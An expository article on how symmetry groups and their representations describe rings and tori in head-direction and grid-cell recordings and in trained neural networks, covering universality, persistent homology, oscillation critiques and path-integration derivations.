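# Symmetry-group representations in brain navigation circuits and trained neural networks

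## Groups, their representations, and what it means for two systems to converge

Neuroscientists have found brain circuits that carry out much of the computation animals use to track their direction and position. Engineers train artificial neural networks to navigate, do arithmetic and predict text. In both kinds of system, the activity often forms the same few patterns: rings, doughnut-shaped surfaces and waves of a fixed frequency. The mathematical theory of groups and their representations describes all of these patterns, but researchers disagree about how deep the similarity is. The answer matters to neuroscientists, who use trained networks as models of brain circuits, and to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute and want to apply their findings about one network to others.

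### Groups and the clock

A group is a set of reversible transformations that can be composed, so that doing one and then another always amounts to a single transformation from the same set. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the formal conditions in *Sequential Group Composition*. Composition must be associative, so that $g(hk) = (gh)k$. One element, the identity, must leave everything unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.

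The hours of a clock meet all of these conditions. The numbers run from 0 to 11, with 0 for twelve o'clock, and addition wraps round at 12, so 7 + 8 gives 3. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 7 is 5, because 7 + 5 wraps round to 0. Mathematicians call this the cyclic group of order 12, and its operation modular addition. The same construction works for any positive whole number, and people who train networks on modular addition often use a prime such as 59 or 113.

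Each hour is also a 30-degree turn of the hour hand. Seven hours is a rotation of 210 degrees, and eight hours is a rotation of 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is three o'clock. Adding hours and composing these rotations are therefore two descriptions of the same group.

Order makes no difference when adding hours on a clock or moving across a flat floor. Three steps east and then two steps north lead to the same place as two steps north and then three east, because each shift moves every point of the plane by the same amount. Groups in which order never matters are called commutative, or Abelian. The moves of a Rubik's cube form a group that is not Abelian. Giving the right face a quarter turn and then the top face a quarter turn leaves the coloured squares in a different arrangement than making the same turns in the reverse order. The two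 faces share an edge, so the first turn moves some pieces into the face that turns second and others out of it.

### Representations and Fourier modes

A representation is a rule $\rho$ that gives each group element a matrix, in such a way that composing elements multiplies matrices: $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$. For the clock, the natural choice gives hour $k$ the matrix that rotates the plane by $30k$ degrees. The sum 7 + 8 = 3 then reads

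$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.87 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the matrix on the right is the rotation by 90 degrees. The entries are sines and cosines, and the multiplication carries out the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of two angles. A problem about wrapping round has become a problem of multiplying and adding a few ordinary numbers, which neural networks can do, at least approximately.

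Running the hand faster gives other representations of the clock. If it turns five times as far each hour, 150 degrees instead of 30, then hour 7 sits at 330 degrees after removing full turns, and hour 8 at 120. These add up to 450, which is the same angle as 90, where hour 3 sits, so the rule still holds. Doubling the original speed also works, but it puts hours 3 and 9 at the same angle and so loses information. Each speed is a frequency, and the cosine and sine at that frequency form a Fourier mode. Frequencies 1 to 5 give such pairs. Frequency 0 gives every hour the number 1, and frequency 6 alternates between 1 and −1, separating even hours from odd. From 7 upwards, the earlier frequencies repeat with the hand running in reverse.

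These seven are the clock's irreducible representations, or irreps, meaning that no change of axes splits any of them into smaller ones. They are the building blocks of larger representations. For example, if each hour has its own slot in a list of twelve, adding an hour can be represented by moving every entry along one place. This gives a representation by 12 × 12 matrices, which the discrete Fourier transform, a change of axes, breaks into exactly the seven irreps (1 + 1 + 5 × 2 = 12 dimensions). Marchetti and colleagues describe the general version of this transform for any finite group.

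Technical papers such as *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) state that all irreps of a commuting group are one-dimensional. That holds over the complex numbers, where a rotation is multiplication by a single number. Ordinary networks have real parameters, so their Fourier coefficients come in conjugate pairs, as *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out. In practice, the smallest unit is usually a sine and cosine pair.

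In a non-commutative group, the order of two moves matters. Single numbers give the same product in either order, so some of the group's irreps must be matrices that do not commute. The six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle have two one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects have irreps of up to six dimensions.

For shifts of the plane, a Fourier mode is a wave with a direction and a spacing, like stripes painted across a floor. A step rotates the wave's sine and cosine pair by an angle that depends on the distance moved across the stripes. Moving along the stripes doesn't change the pair, so one wave can't determine position in that direction. Two waves in different directions give two independent angles, and the set of all pairs of angles is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

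In machine learning and neuroscience, "representation" also means the activity by which a network or a brain stands for something. *Provable Scaling Laws* distinguishes the two senses, as do many papers in the area. It is better to call a pattern of activity a "code" and keep "representation" for the rule that assigns matrices.

### Cells that track heading and position

Each head-direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in that cell's preferred direction relative to the world. Other cells respond to how fast the head is turning. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* recounts how these two kinds of cell, together with the wiring between two of the regions involved, led theorists to propose that head-direction cells form a ring attractor. In a ring attractor, cells with similar preferences excite one another, which sustains a single bump of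 activity that can sit anywhere on the ring. Heading is a rotation, so the group consists of the rotations of a clock hand that can stop at any angle, including between the hours. Researchers have reported compass-like codes in flies, monarch butterflies and rodents, according to *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*.

Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) credits the discovery to Hafting and colleagues (2005). Stensola and colleagues later found that grid cells come in modules, and a rodent has a handful of them. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift.

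These cells are usually thought to support path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. If $g(x)$ is the activity at position $x$, a step $\Delta x$ has to turn it into $g(x + \Delta x)$. Dorrell and Whittington explain why a module suits this task. Each cell's lattice in a module is a shifted copy of every other's, so the active cell and the step together determine which cell fires next, wherever the animal is. If each cell instead fired at several random places, the next cell would also depend on which of those places the animal was in. Whether the adding happens among the grid cells or upstream of them is still open, according to *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, a study of mice.

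Path integration and modular addition are instances of the same task, which Marchetti and colleagues define for all groups. A network receives a sequence of group elements $g_1, \dots, g_k$ and has to output their product. The task is modular addition when the sequence is two elements of a cyclic group, path integration when it is a series of displacements, and tracking the state of a Rubik's cube when it is a series of face turns.

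They also prove that no linear map can do this for any code that is centred on zero and isn't zero throughout. On the clock, adding the arrows that point to 7 and 8 gives an arrow that points halfway between them, at 7.5. To reach 3, a system has to add the angles, which requires a nonlinear step that mixes the two inputs.

The two tasks differ in ways that affect any comparison. A network that does modular addition usually receives both numbers as new, noise-free inputs and computes the sum once. An animal stores its current position in its neural activity, estimates its movements from imperfect senses, and has to keep updating its position for as long as it walks.

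### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tested whether systems that solve the same task solve it in the same way. They trained four image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy. They then paired units across networks by how closely their activity correlated. In the first layer the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some units had a close match in the other network and others had none. Groups of units in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace of activity, even though the individual units differed.

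In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a general hypothesis, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input that some part of the network's activity tracks, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that link them. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several families of image network, but called this evidence anecdotal. If the strongest form of the hypothesis held, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". They also speculated that universality might extend to brains, where neuroscientists believe there are curve detectors too.

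Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while weak universality is the claim only that models share common principles, which each realises in a somewhat arbitrary way. If a hundred networks learned to add hours on a clock, strong universality would predict that they all use the same frequency, say 1. Under weak universality, they would all use rotations, but the frequencies would vary. One network might use frequency 1, another frequency 5, and a third frequencies 3 and 4, which together identify the hour by giving its remainders on division by four and three respectively. In small networks trained to compose group elements, Chughtai and colleagues found weak universality. The networks all used the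 same family of solutions, but the particular irreps varied with the random seed.

The terms have since changed meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses weak universality to mean that models converge on algorithms or recurring computational patterns even if their codes differ, and strong universality to mean that the codes themselves approach a common form. The survey presents strong universality as the stronger claim, yet two networks could in principle have identical codes for their inputs and process them by different algorithms. The clock networks with different frequencies count as weakly universal under either definition. Networks with matching codes but different algorithms fit neither definition well and can't be placed on a single scale from weak to strong.

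*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of language models for programming, similarly objects that asking whether circuits are universal combines at least three questions. In the two models it compared, the same concepts had their own circuits, but the models processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently across layers. With only two models, the study cannot determine which difference between them explains these mismatches.

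*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists many cases of similar codes across artificial networks and some across networks and brains, but calls the extent of the match with brains controversial. It also raises the possibility that the internal structure of trained networks mostly reflects the structure of their data. If so, two systems could look alike because they learned from similar data, even if their learning rules differ.

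### Five levels of agreement

Two systems whose codes have an underlying symmetry group can converge in five fairly distinct ways: in the topology of their sets of states, the irreps present, their geometry, the tuning of single units, and the mechanism that updates the state.

Topology ignores all stretching and bending. It records how many separate pieces the set of states has, how many loops, and how many enclosed hollows. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, list the counts for the shapes that matter most here: 1, 0, 0 for a disc, 1, 1, 0 for a circle and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. A fly's compass and a network that adds hours agree in topology if the states of each form one closed loop. (With twelve hours the loop is more like a string of beads, and the analyst has to join up the neighbours.)

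Systems whose activity forms the same loop can contain different irreps. For the hours of a twelve-hour clock, hour 3 sits between 2 and 4 on the loop at frequency 1, but between 8 and 10 at frequency 5. The twelve notes of the chromatic scale can likewise be arranged in a circle by semitones or by fifths. The loops at the two frequencies have the same topology, but a Fourier transform of the activity can distinguish them.

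Geometry is the set of distances between all pairs of states, and it determines what a simple decoder can read out. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, analyze neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge. When each neuron responds to a wide range of orientations, the states lie close to a flat circle. With narrow tuning, they form a loop that twists through many dimensions, and edges 30 degrees apart can be as distinct in the code as edges 90 degrees apart. Both codes are closed loops with the same Fourier modes, but the high frequencies are much stronger in the narrowly tuned one.

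On the clock, with frequency 1 alone, a straight cut across the dial can separate hours 0 to 5 from hours 6 to 11, but no straight cut separates odd hours from even. Adding frequency 6 lets a linear classifier separate them. But the presence of a frequency doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can use it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found the same Fourier peaks in the number codes of many different language models, but only some combinations of data, architecture and training method produced codes from which a linear classifier could read off the numbers' remainders.

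Geometry can also depend on things that have little to do with the task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. One task was to remember three binary values, and the networks solved it with eight resting states at the corners of a rough cube. Standard measures of geometric similarity grouped the networks by architecture, and some trained networks resembled untrained ones of the same architecture more than they resembled trained ones of another. But the map of resting states and the routes between them was much the same across architectures, though this comparison excluded the under 10 per cent of networks with an unusual number of resting states.

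A unit's tuning describes which hours, headings or places make it active. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that tuning determines geometry but not vice versa, because rotating the whole cloud of states changes how every unit responds while preserving all distances. For example, two units that carry the cosine and sine of the hour form a circle, and so do twelve units that each peak at a different hour and fall off as a cosine. The distances in the two circles are identical apart from overall scale. Li and colleagues saw a looser case of this in image classifiers, which shared subspaces but had mismatched units.

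Mechanism is how the system gets from one state to the next. A continuous attractor network, the leading model for both head-direction and grid cells, moves a bump of activity. In the version Dorrell and Whittington describe, extra cells respond both to the current state and to movement in one direction. They project back to the main population with an offset, so movement in that direction shifts the bump the same way. Another network could hold the same bump on the same ring but look up each result in a table of all 144 sums of two clock hours. Recordings of the states alone would not distinguish the two mechanisms. Researchers can disagree about the mechanism even with full access to the weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, for example, dispute an earlier claim that networks with the same circular number codes add by two different procedures.

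In grid cells, one level can determine little about the next. The population activity of a module forms a torus, but a torus does not guarantee the hexagonal firing pattern. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, tested whether the pattern follows from the torus, using a small network built to contain one. The network mapped each position to a point on a torus and from there to 32 output units with non-negative activity. It was trained to change its activity in proportion to small steps in space and to give the torus a chosen size, meaning how widely it spreads in the space of activity.

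The units developed hexagonal firing fields when the torus was of intermediate size, diffuse fields when it was small, and fields closer to a square lattice when it was large. The tuning changed even though the topology and the rule about local distances stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues built the torus into their network, so it provides no evidence about how a brain would come to have one, and they leave open what selects the hexagonal pattern in real grid cells. Other theorists point to the constraint that firing rates cannot be negative, which in their analyses favours hexagonal combinations of waves.

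## Recordings of head-direction and grid cells in brains

To find out whether a brain circuit's states form a ring or a torus, researchers have to record many of its neurons at once. The firing rates of $N$ neurons at any moment define a point in $N$-dimensional space, and over a session these points form a cloud. Researchers can study the cloud's shape without knowing where the animal was or which way it faced.

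### The ring in head-direction cells

The anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus has a few thousand neurons, many of them head-direction cells. Neuroscientists recorded from it in seven mice that foraged in an open arena and then slept. The sessions good enough for decoding had only 9 to 50 neurons each. An analysis published in 2019 used every recorded cell in the nucleus, whether or not it responded to heading. While the mice were awake, the neurons' joint activity patterns, plotted as points, formed a single closed loop, even though the animals' position, heading, running speed and turning speed all varied.

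The analysts fitted a curve to the loop and marked off equal lengths along it, still without using the measured head angle. After they chose a starting point and a direction of rotation, position along the curve closely matched the real angle. Equal turns of the head therefore moved the state by equal distances, a geometric property that the loop's topology does not guarantee. A circuit that adds up turns needs this property because a 30-degree turn must have the same effect from every starting angle.

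The ring in awake mice is weak evidence about the circuit, however. Heading is itself a circle, so any group of cells that reports it will trace a loop, even if each cell takes its heading directly from the senses. Sleep provides a better test. During rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the loop was nearly identical to the waking one, although the head was still. The cells' combined activity moved around the loop at random, spent about equal time at each angle, and tended to return to the loop after leaving it. This random movement was 20 to 50 times faster than predicted by a model with independent noise in each neuron. Noise in the input that normally signals turning would account for the difference. The recordings do not show whether the thalamus sustains the ring alone or needs other regions.

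*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, a separate analysis of published recordings from this nucleus and a connected region, also found one loop in both waking and REM sleep.

In non-REM sleep, however, the overall firing rate rose and fell, and the states spread into a cone, with the waking ring as its rim and near-silent states at its tip. A cone has no hole, so a test for loops finds none, although the angle around the cone still corresponds to heading. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) later processed such recordings differently and detected a circle in slow-wave sleep, the deep part of non-REM sleep.

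### How persistent homology counts holes

Strictly speaking, a scatter of separate points has no loops, so persistent homology, the method behind most of these results, examines the scatter at every scale. The analyst places a ball of the same radius around each point and lets the radius grow from zero. Each point starts as a separate piece, and the pieces merge as the balls overlap. If the points lie around a ring, at some radius the balls form a closed chain with a hole in the middle. At a larger radius they fill the hole.

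The method draws each hole as a bar that runs from the radius at which the hole appears to the radius at which it closes. Holes that belong to the overall shape produce longer bars than chance gaps between neighbouring points. In one awake mouse, the bar for the head-direction ring ran from a radius of about 16 to about 43, in units of the square root of firing rate.

A torus should produce four long bars: one for its single piece, two for its loops and one for the cavity inside the tube. A sphere also has one piece and one cavity, but no lasting loops.

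### The torus in rat grid cells

Revealing a two-dimensional surface takes more than the few dozen neurons that are enough to reveal a ring, because the surface has far more states to cover. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used Neuropixels probes, which are silicon needles with many closely spaced recording sites. Four recordings from three rats yielded 7,671 neurons in and next to the entorhinal cortex. The researchers grouped cells by the similarity of their firing maps and found six grid modules. They excluded grid cells that also responded to head direction, which left between 65 and 149 cells per module.

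The rats searched for crumbs in a box 1.5 metres square. For each module, the researchers smoothed the spikes and kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity. They then reduced the data to the six dimensions along which activity varied most, and thinned the 15,000 points to 1,200.

All six modules had the four long bars of a torus. As a control, Gardner and colleagues shifted the cells' spike trains in time at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. No bar in the shuffled data lasted as long as the four real ones. This control rules out uncoordinated firing as the source of the long bars, but it doesn't compare the torus with other shapes that coordinated cells might form. The real data also contained short bars, as did simulated attractor networks and points drawn from perfect tori.

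Each of the two loops yields an angle at every moment of the recording. The two angles changed along directions 60 degrees apart, as expected for a hexagonal lattice, rather than the 90 degrees expected for a square one. Most cells fired at many places in the box but at only one place on the torus. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's position in the box did. One possible reason is that a position decoded from neurons can reflect the rat's own errors about where it is, which a camera can't detect.

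In a plain box, though, a torus nearly follows mathematically from the firing maps. If every cell's map is a shifted copy of the same lattice, the population's activity repeats whenever the rat moves one full lattice step. Treating all places with the same activity as one place turns the floor into a torus. Stronger evidence has to come from conditions in which the regular lattice is disturbed or the animal isn't moving.

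### Warped grids and sleep

Walls, corners, landmarks and reward sites can distort grid cells' hexagonal firing pattern. Dorrell and Whittington cite several studies of this, including *Grid cell symmetry is shaped by environmental geometry* and *Grid-cell distortion along geometric borders*. Those two measured where individual cells fire, before recordings were large enough to show a module's topology. They therefore did not establish whether the population's states had changed or only how those states map to positions on the floor.

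Gardner and colleagues measured topology in one such environment, a raised track in the shape of a wagon wheel. The cells' firing maps became less regular, but the four long bars remained. Cells also stayed near their places on the torus, with preferred positions moving by 31.5 degrees on average between the box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. They concluded that the distortion arises in the mapping from the room to the torus, and that the torus stays the same.

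Running around the track's circular paths might add loops to the data, a concern raised in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025). Such loops would not easily explain why each cell kept its position on the torus, and the concern doesn't apply to recordings made during sleep.

The rats slept in a small, high-walled box. Gardner and colleagues found a torus in five of the six modules in REM sleep and in four of the six in slow-wave sleep, and the cells were again near their waking positions on it. One module, with 72 cells, had no torus in either stage, possibly because it had too few cells. Another had a torus in REM sleep but not in slow-wave sleep. The researchers split that module's cells into three classes by the rhythm of their firing and found a torus in one class, 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts. They split the cells after finding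 no torus in the whole module, which weakens this evidence, though the bursting cells also had the sharpest tuning to the torus in the other modules.

Attractor networks can produce a torus, and so can feedforward circuits, in which outside inputs impose the grid pattern on each cell. Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict a torus that stays the same when the inputs change. Activity in the neighbouring hippocampus, for example, changes between environments and during sleep. They do not rule out feedforward mechanisms working alongside an attractor.

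### Mice on a wheel and pups with closed eyes

If the torus is a property of the circuit, it should appear even when an animal moves along a line. Hermansen and colleagues tested this in existing recordings from mice. They grouped neurons by how their activity correlated over time, without using spatial information, then applied persistent homology to each group.

In one mouse, the activity of 211 cells formed a torus both when the animal roamed an open arena and when it ran on a wheel with its head fixed. Each cell had the same position on the torus in both conditions. Other mice ran on a wheel through a virtual corridor 400 centimetres long that repeated endlessly. On one recording day, Hermansen and colleagues found three groups, of 25, 49 and 65 neurons, whose bars suggested tori. Each group's activity appeared to cover its whole torus, although the mouse only ran straight ahead. A straight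 path can do this because it winds diagonally around the torus and never returns exactly to its starting point, unless the two angles that give its position on the torus advance in a ratio of whole numbers.

The researchers found 17 more toroidal groups in the remaining 118 recordings. This number is weak evidence of how common the torus is, because they counted a group as a grid module only if its cells' tuning matched an ideal hexagonal torus.

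The same mice provide some evidence that both their own movement and vision affect the state. When the experimenters halved the speed of the virtual corridor relative to the wheel, the mice had to run further per trip, and the path on the torus for each trip became longer in 14 of 15 groups. Lowering the contrast of the visual cues quickly disrupted the match between torus and corridor, and restoring the contrast brought the earlier match back. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* describes related experiments that set a fly's view in conflict with its own turning. The bump of activity in the fly's compass may then follow only partly, jump or become unstable.

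In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) recorded from rat pups to test whether animals learn the torus from experience of exploring. They detected rings by the ninth day after birth and tori by the tenth, before the pups' eyes and ears had opened and before they could walk on four legs. The tori were already organized into separate modules. The pups began to explore at about 15 or 16 days. Their maps then gradually aligned with landmarks, and by three weeks the cells had stable, periodic firing fields.

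This is relevant to whether a shared shape merely reflects shared data. The pups had almost no experience of moving through space, so their tori cannot be a summary of that experience. The structure must have come from growth, evolution or spontaneous activity before the eyes open. An artificial network that starts from random weights and acquires a torus by training develops it differently.

### Oscillations and the detection of the torus

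Di Sarra and colleagues reanalysed Gardner's open-box recordings, and their results are the most direct challenge to the usual reading of the rat data. They replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores from 0 to 1, one for the loops and one for the cavity, which measure how closely the bars match those of an ideal torus. The scores differed considerably between modules. One module scored 0.77 for the loops and 0.81 for the cavity, while the weakest, the 72-cell module that had no torus during sleep, scored 0.60 and 0.34.

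They then shifted each spike by a random amount of time drawn from a bell curve. In one module, a typical shift of 125 milliseconds lowered one score only from 0.79 to 0.73 and the other from 0.80 to 0.75. Larger shifts made the torus disappear abruptly but hardly changed the hexagonal firing maps.

| Recording | Grid spacing (cm) | Jitter at which the torus is lost (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Rat R, module 1, day 2 | 58 | 103 |
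| Rat Q, module 1 | 70 | 179 |
| Rat R, module 2, day 2 | 79 | 428 |
| Rat R, module 2, day 1 | 85 | 294 |
| Rat Q, module 2 | 99 | 250 |
| Rat R, module 3, day 1 | 121 | 484 |

The firing maps stay regular because the rat moves only a short distance during the time shift. Rat R averaged about 16 centimetres per second on the first day, so a shift of 484 milliseconds moves a spike by about 8 centimetres, which is small compared with the 121 centimetres between fields in the module. But the same shift disrupts which cells fire together at a given moment, and persistent homology is applied to those momentary patterns. Cells can therefore have regular firing maps, averaged over a whole session, without producing a detectable torus.

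Di Sarra and colleagues noticed that the critical shifts are close to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta (about 125 milliseconds) and eta (about 250 milliseconds). But jitter destroys every kind of coordination at those time scales, so the test alone can't distinguish rhythms from other kinds of coordination. The critical shifts are also noisy, since the same module gave 294 milliseconds on one day and 428 milliseconds on another.

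To isolate the effect of the rhythms, they simulated 75 neurons with hexagonal firing fields, no connections between them and random spiking. With a shared oscillation in their firing rates, the neurons produced bars like those in the real data. Without it, the scores were much lower and varied widely from run to run. The torus still appeared when the firing fields were displaced by up to 10 or 15 per cent of the grid spacing, and it also appeared with square lattices. A single rhythm of almost any frequency raised the average score, but results were most consistent near theta and eta.

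The simulation's implications for brains depend on the oscillation's role in the model. The model neurons' underlying firing rates repeat with the lattice, so without noise their states would trace a torus with or without a rhythm. The rhythm affects how well a limited sample of noisy spikes reveals that torus. The standard analysis keeps only the moments of highest total activity. If the neurons share a rhythm, these are the peaks at which many cells fire together in an orderly pattern; otherwise, they are mostly moments when several neurons happened to fire more than usual. When di Sarra and colleagues picked moments at random instead, the scores fell sharply for the real data and the oscillating model, but rose for the model without oscillations. This result fits an effect on detection better than the idea that oscillations create the torus.

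Simulated neurons with no connections to each other produced a convincing torus, so a torus in an awake rat in an open box is not evidence of an attractor network. Di Sarra and colleagues think their results fit feedforward models better, though they accept that recurrent connections may stabilise the pattern.

They did not analyse the wagon-wheel or sleep recordings, which provide the strongest evidence for an attractor. The rat's actual path drives every neuron in their model, so some other source would have to keep the cells coordinated during sleep, when there is no path. Theta is also weak in slow-wave sleep, and in rat pups the toroidal groups show no theta rhythm until about day 14, several days after the torus appears. So theta can't be essential, although slower rhythms could still help.

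### Three dimensions

The hexagonal lattice is the densest way to arrange equal circles on a floor. According to Weizmann USA, which supports the institute where one of the teams worked, many researchers expected grid cells' firing fields in three dimensions to be stacked like oranges in a pyramid. In *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2021) recorded from bats flying freely in a large room and found no such lattice. Neighbouring fields tended to be a characteristic distance apart, but this local order did not extend across the room.

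Grid cells' firing fields were even less ordered in rats climbing through a three-dimensional frame. Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Map 3D Spaces Surprises Brain Researchers* (2021) reports that Kate Jeffery's group found the fields scattered as if at random, with no hexagonal pattern. Both experiments measured the firing fields of single cells, not the topology of a module, so the loss of the lattice didn't show that the torus was lost too.

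*A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* (Qi and Yartsev, 2026) reports large-scale wireless recordings of grid-cell populations in the entorhinal cortex of bats foraging in flight. Grid cells fired periodically when the bats flew structured routes, and groups of cells from one module had topological signatures consistent with a two-dimensional torus. The bats' individual flight paths were largely planar, both in the wild and in the laboratory.

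This could reconcile the results in bats. If a bat's grid cells fire in the same two-dimensional grid on whatever plane it is flying in, and the plane differs from flight to flight, a map that pools all the flights could look disordered. It is unknown whether this explanation also applies to climbing rats.

The group of shifts in a volume has three independent directions, and Xu and colleagues argue that the ideal code for it would be a torus with three angles. A module with only two angles can track shifts within a plane, but not along the third direction. The bat's code would then match the symmetry of its usual flight paths, but only part of the symmetry of the space it flies in. Xu and colleagues suggest that reusing the two-angle code may be good enough for an animal that rarely needs precise path integration in all three directions.

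### From a torus of states to the composition of movements

A torus is the right shape for a code on which shifts of the plane act, and mathematical arguments about path integration explain why one might expect it. But shape alone is not an action of the group. If $\phi(x)$ is the pair of angles at position $x$, a step $\Delta x$ would have to rotate the angles by an amount that depends only on the step:

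$$\phi(x + \Delta x) = \phi(x) + K\,\Delta x \pmod{2\pi}$$

where $K$ is a matrix fixed by the spacing and orientation of the lattice. Persistent homology doesn't test this equation. Its four bars would look much the same if a step moved the state far in one corner of the room and barely at all in another.

Some recordings come closer to testing the equation. Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*, unwrapped the torus into a flat sheet by following the two angles through time and adding a full turn whenever one wrapped round. They recovered the shape of short stretches of the animal's path from one module, with no information about its position, so the equation must hold fairly well over short distances. In a warped environment it can hold only approximately, because the same step moves the state by different amounts in different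 places, even though the topology is unchanged.

Even a perfect fit would not show whether grid cells add up the animal's movements or receive the result from upstream. It would also not show that any circuit adds movements, because landmarks could supply the position afresh at every moment and produce the same sequence of states in an awake animal. The sleep recordings are evidence against a code that depends on landmarks alone, but they cannot test whether the circuit adds movements correctly, because a sleeping animal is not moving around.

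In attractor models, the bump is usually shifted by cells that respond to both position and heading. Gardner and colleagues excluded these cells, but Hermansen and colleagues found a group of 75 of them in one of the same rats. The group's states formed a torus with three angles, two for position and one for head direction. These cells carry the kind of information the models require, but the recordings do not show whether their connections shift the bump in the direction the rat is moving.

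## Mathematical arguments that path integration requires a group representation

An animal that tracks its position by adding up its movements needs a code in which a given step has the same effect wherever it starts. Theorists have shown that if a matrix carries out each step, the code has to be a mixture of Fourier modes and its states have to lie on a torus. The derivation is short and assumes little more than that firing rates are bounded and steps across a floor commute. It doesn't explain the hexagonal lattice, though, and it excludes very few codes when there are many neurons.

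### From movements to matrices

Let $g(x)$ be the list of firing rates of $N$ neurons when the animal is at position $x$. Suppose that every step $d$ has a matrix $W(d)$ such that

$$g(x + d) = W(d)\,g(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The matrix depends on the step but not on the starting point. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, call a code with this property actionable. An animal that has stepped north, east and south can use the code to work out that a step west leads home, even if it has never taken that path.

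In this equation, the step determines which matrix multiplies the activity, so the two inputs interact. Marchetti and colleagues' proof that no linear map can compose group elements doesn't apply here, because it concerns maps that add separate contributions from the two inputs.

Now let the animal take a step $d_1$ and then a step $d_2$. Its activity becomes $W(d_2)W(d_1)g(x)$. But the animal has arrived at $x + d_1 + d_2$, where its activity must also be $W(d_1 + d_2)g(x)$. Therefore

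$$W(d_1 + d_2) = W(d_2)\,W(d_1)$$

on every coded state and every weighted sum of coded states. Composing steps multiplies matrices, so the matrices are a representation of the group of shifts. What they do to patterns of activity outside that set is left open.

Gao, Xie and colleagues, in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2021), state the same condition for updates of any kind. If $F(v, d)$ is the activity that step $d$ produces from activity $v$, then $F(v, 0) = v$ and $F(F(v, d_1), d_2) = F(v, d_1 + d_2)$. They call this a necessary condition of self-consistency. A system that violated it would reach different states depending on whether the animal made the same movement in one step or two. The condition is so weak that it implies almost nothing specific about brains. The stronger conclusions come from combining it with limits on firing rates.

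### Bounded firing rates leave only rotations

If the animal kept repeating the same step, any component of the activity that $W(d)$ enlarged would grow each time and soon require impossibly high firing rates. A component that $W(d)$ shrank would grow in the same way when the animal walked back.

Steady growth is impossible too, which excludes an otherwise attractive code. Let two units carry the east–west and north–south coordinates, and let a third stay at 1. The matrix

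$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & d_x \\ 0 & 1 & d_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

updates these three numbers correctly for any step. As Dorrell and colleagues point out, however, the activity has no upper limit and can also be negative.

What remains, after a suitable change of axes, is rotation. Steps across a floor commute, so their matrices commute as well, and a single change of axes works for all of them. In the new axes, each $W(d)$ has blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Some blocks are just the number 1, for components that never change. The others are two-by-two rotations:

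$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos(k_j \cdot d) & -\sin(k_j \cdot d) \\ \sin(k_j \cdot d) & \cos(k_j \cdot d) \end{pmatrix}$$

The angle has the form $k_j \cdot d$ because angles must add when steps add and must vary smoothly with the step. The vector $k_j$ sets the direction and spacing of a wave across the floor. If the wave's stripes are 60 centimetres apart, a 10-centimetre step straight across them turns the block by 60 degrees.

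Starting from the origin, $g(x) = W(x)g(0)$, and multiplying this out gives

$$g(x) = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left[ a_j \cos(k_j \cdot x) + b_j \sin(k_j \cdot x) \right], \qquad D < \frac{N}{2}.$$

Each $a_j$ and $b_j$ contains one number per neuron, which specifies how strongly that neuron responds to the wave. Each wave takes up two dimensions of the activity, so $N$ neurons can represent fewer than $N/2$ waves.

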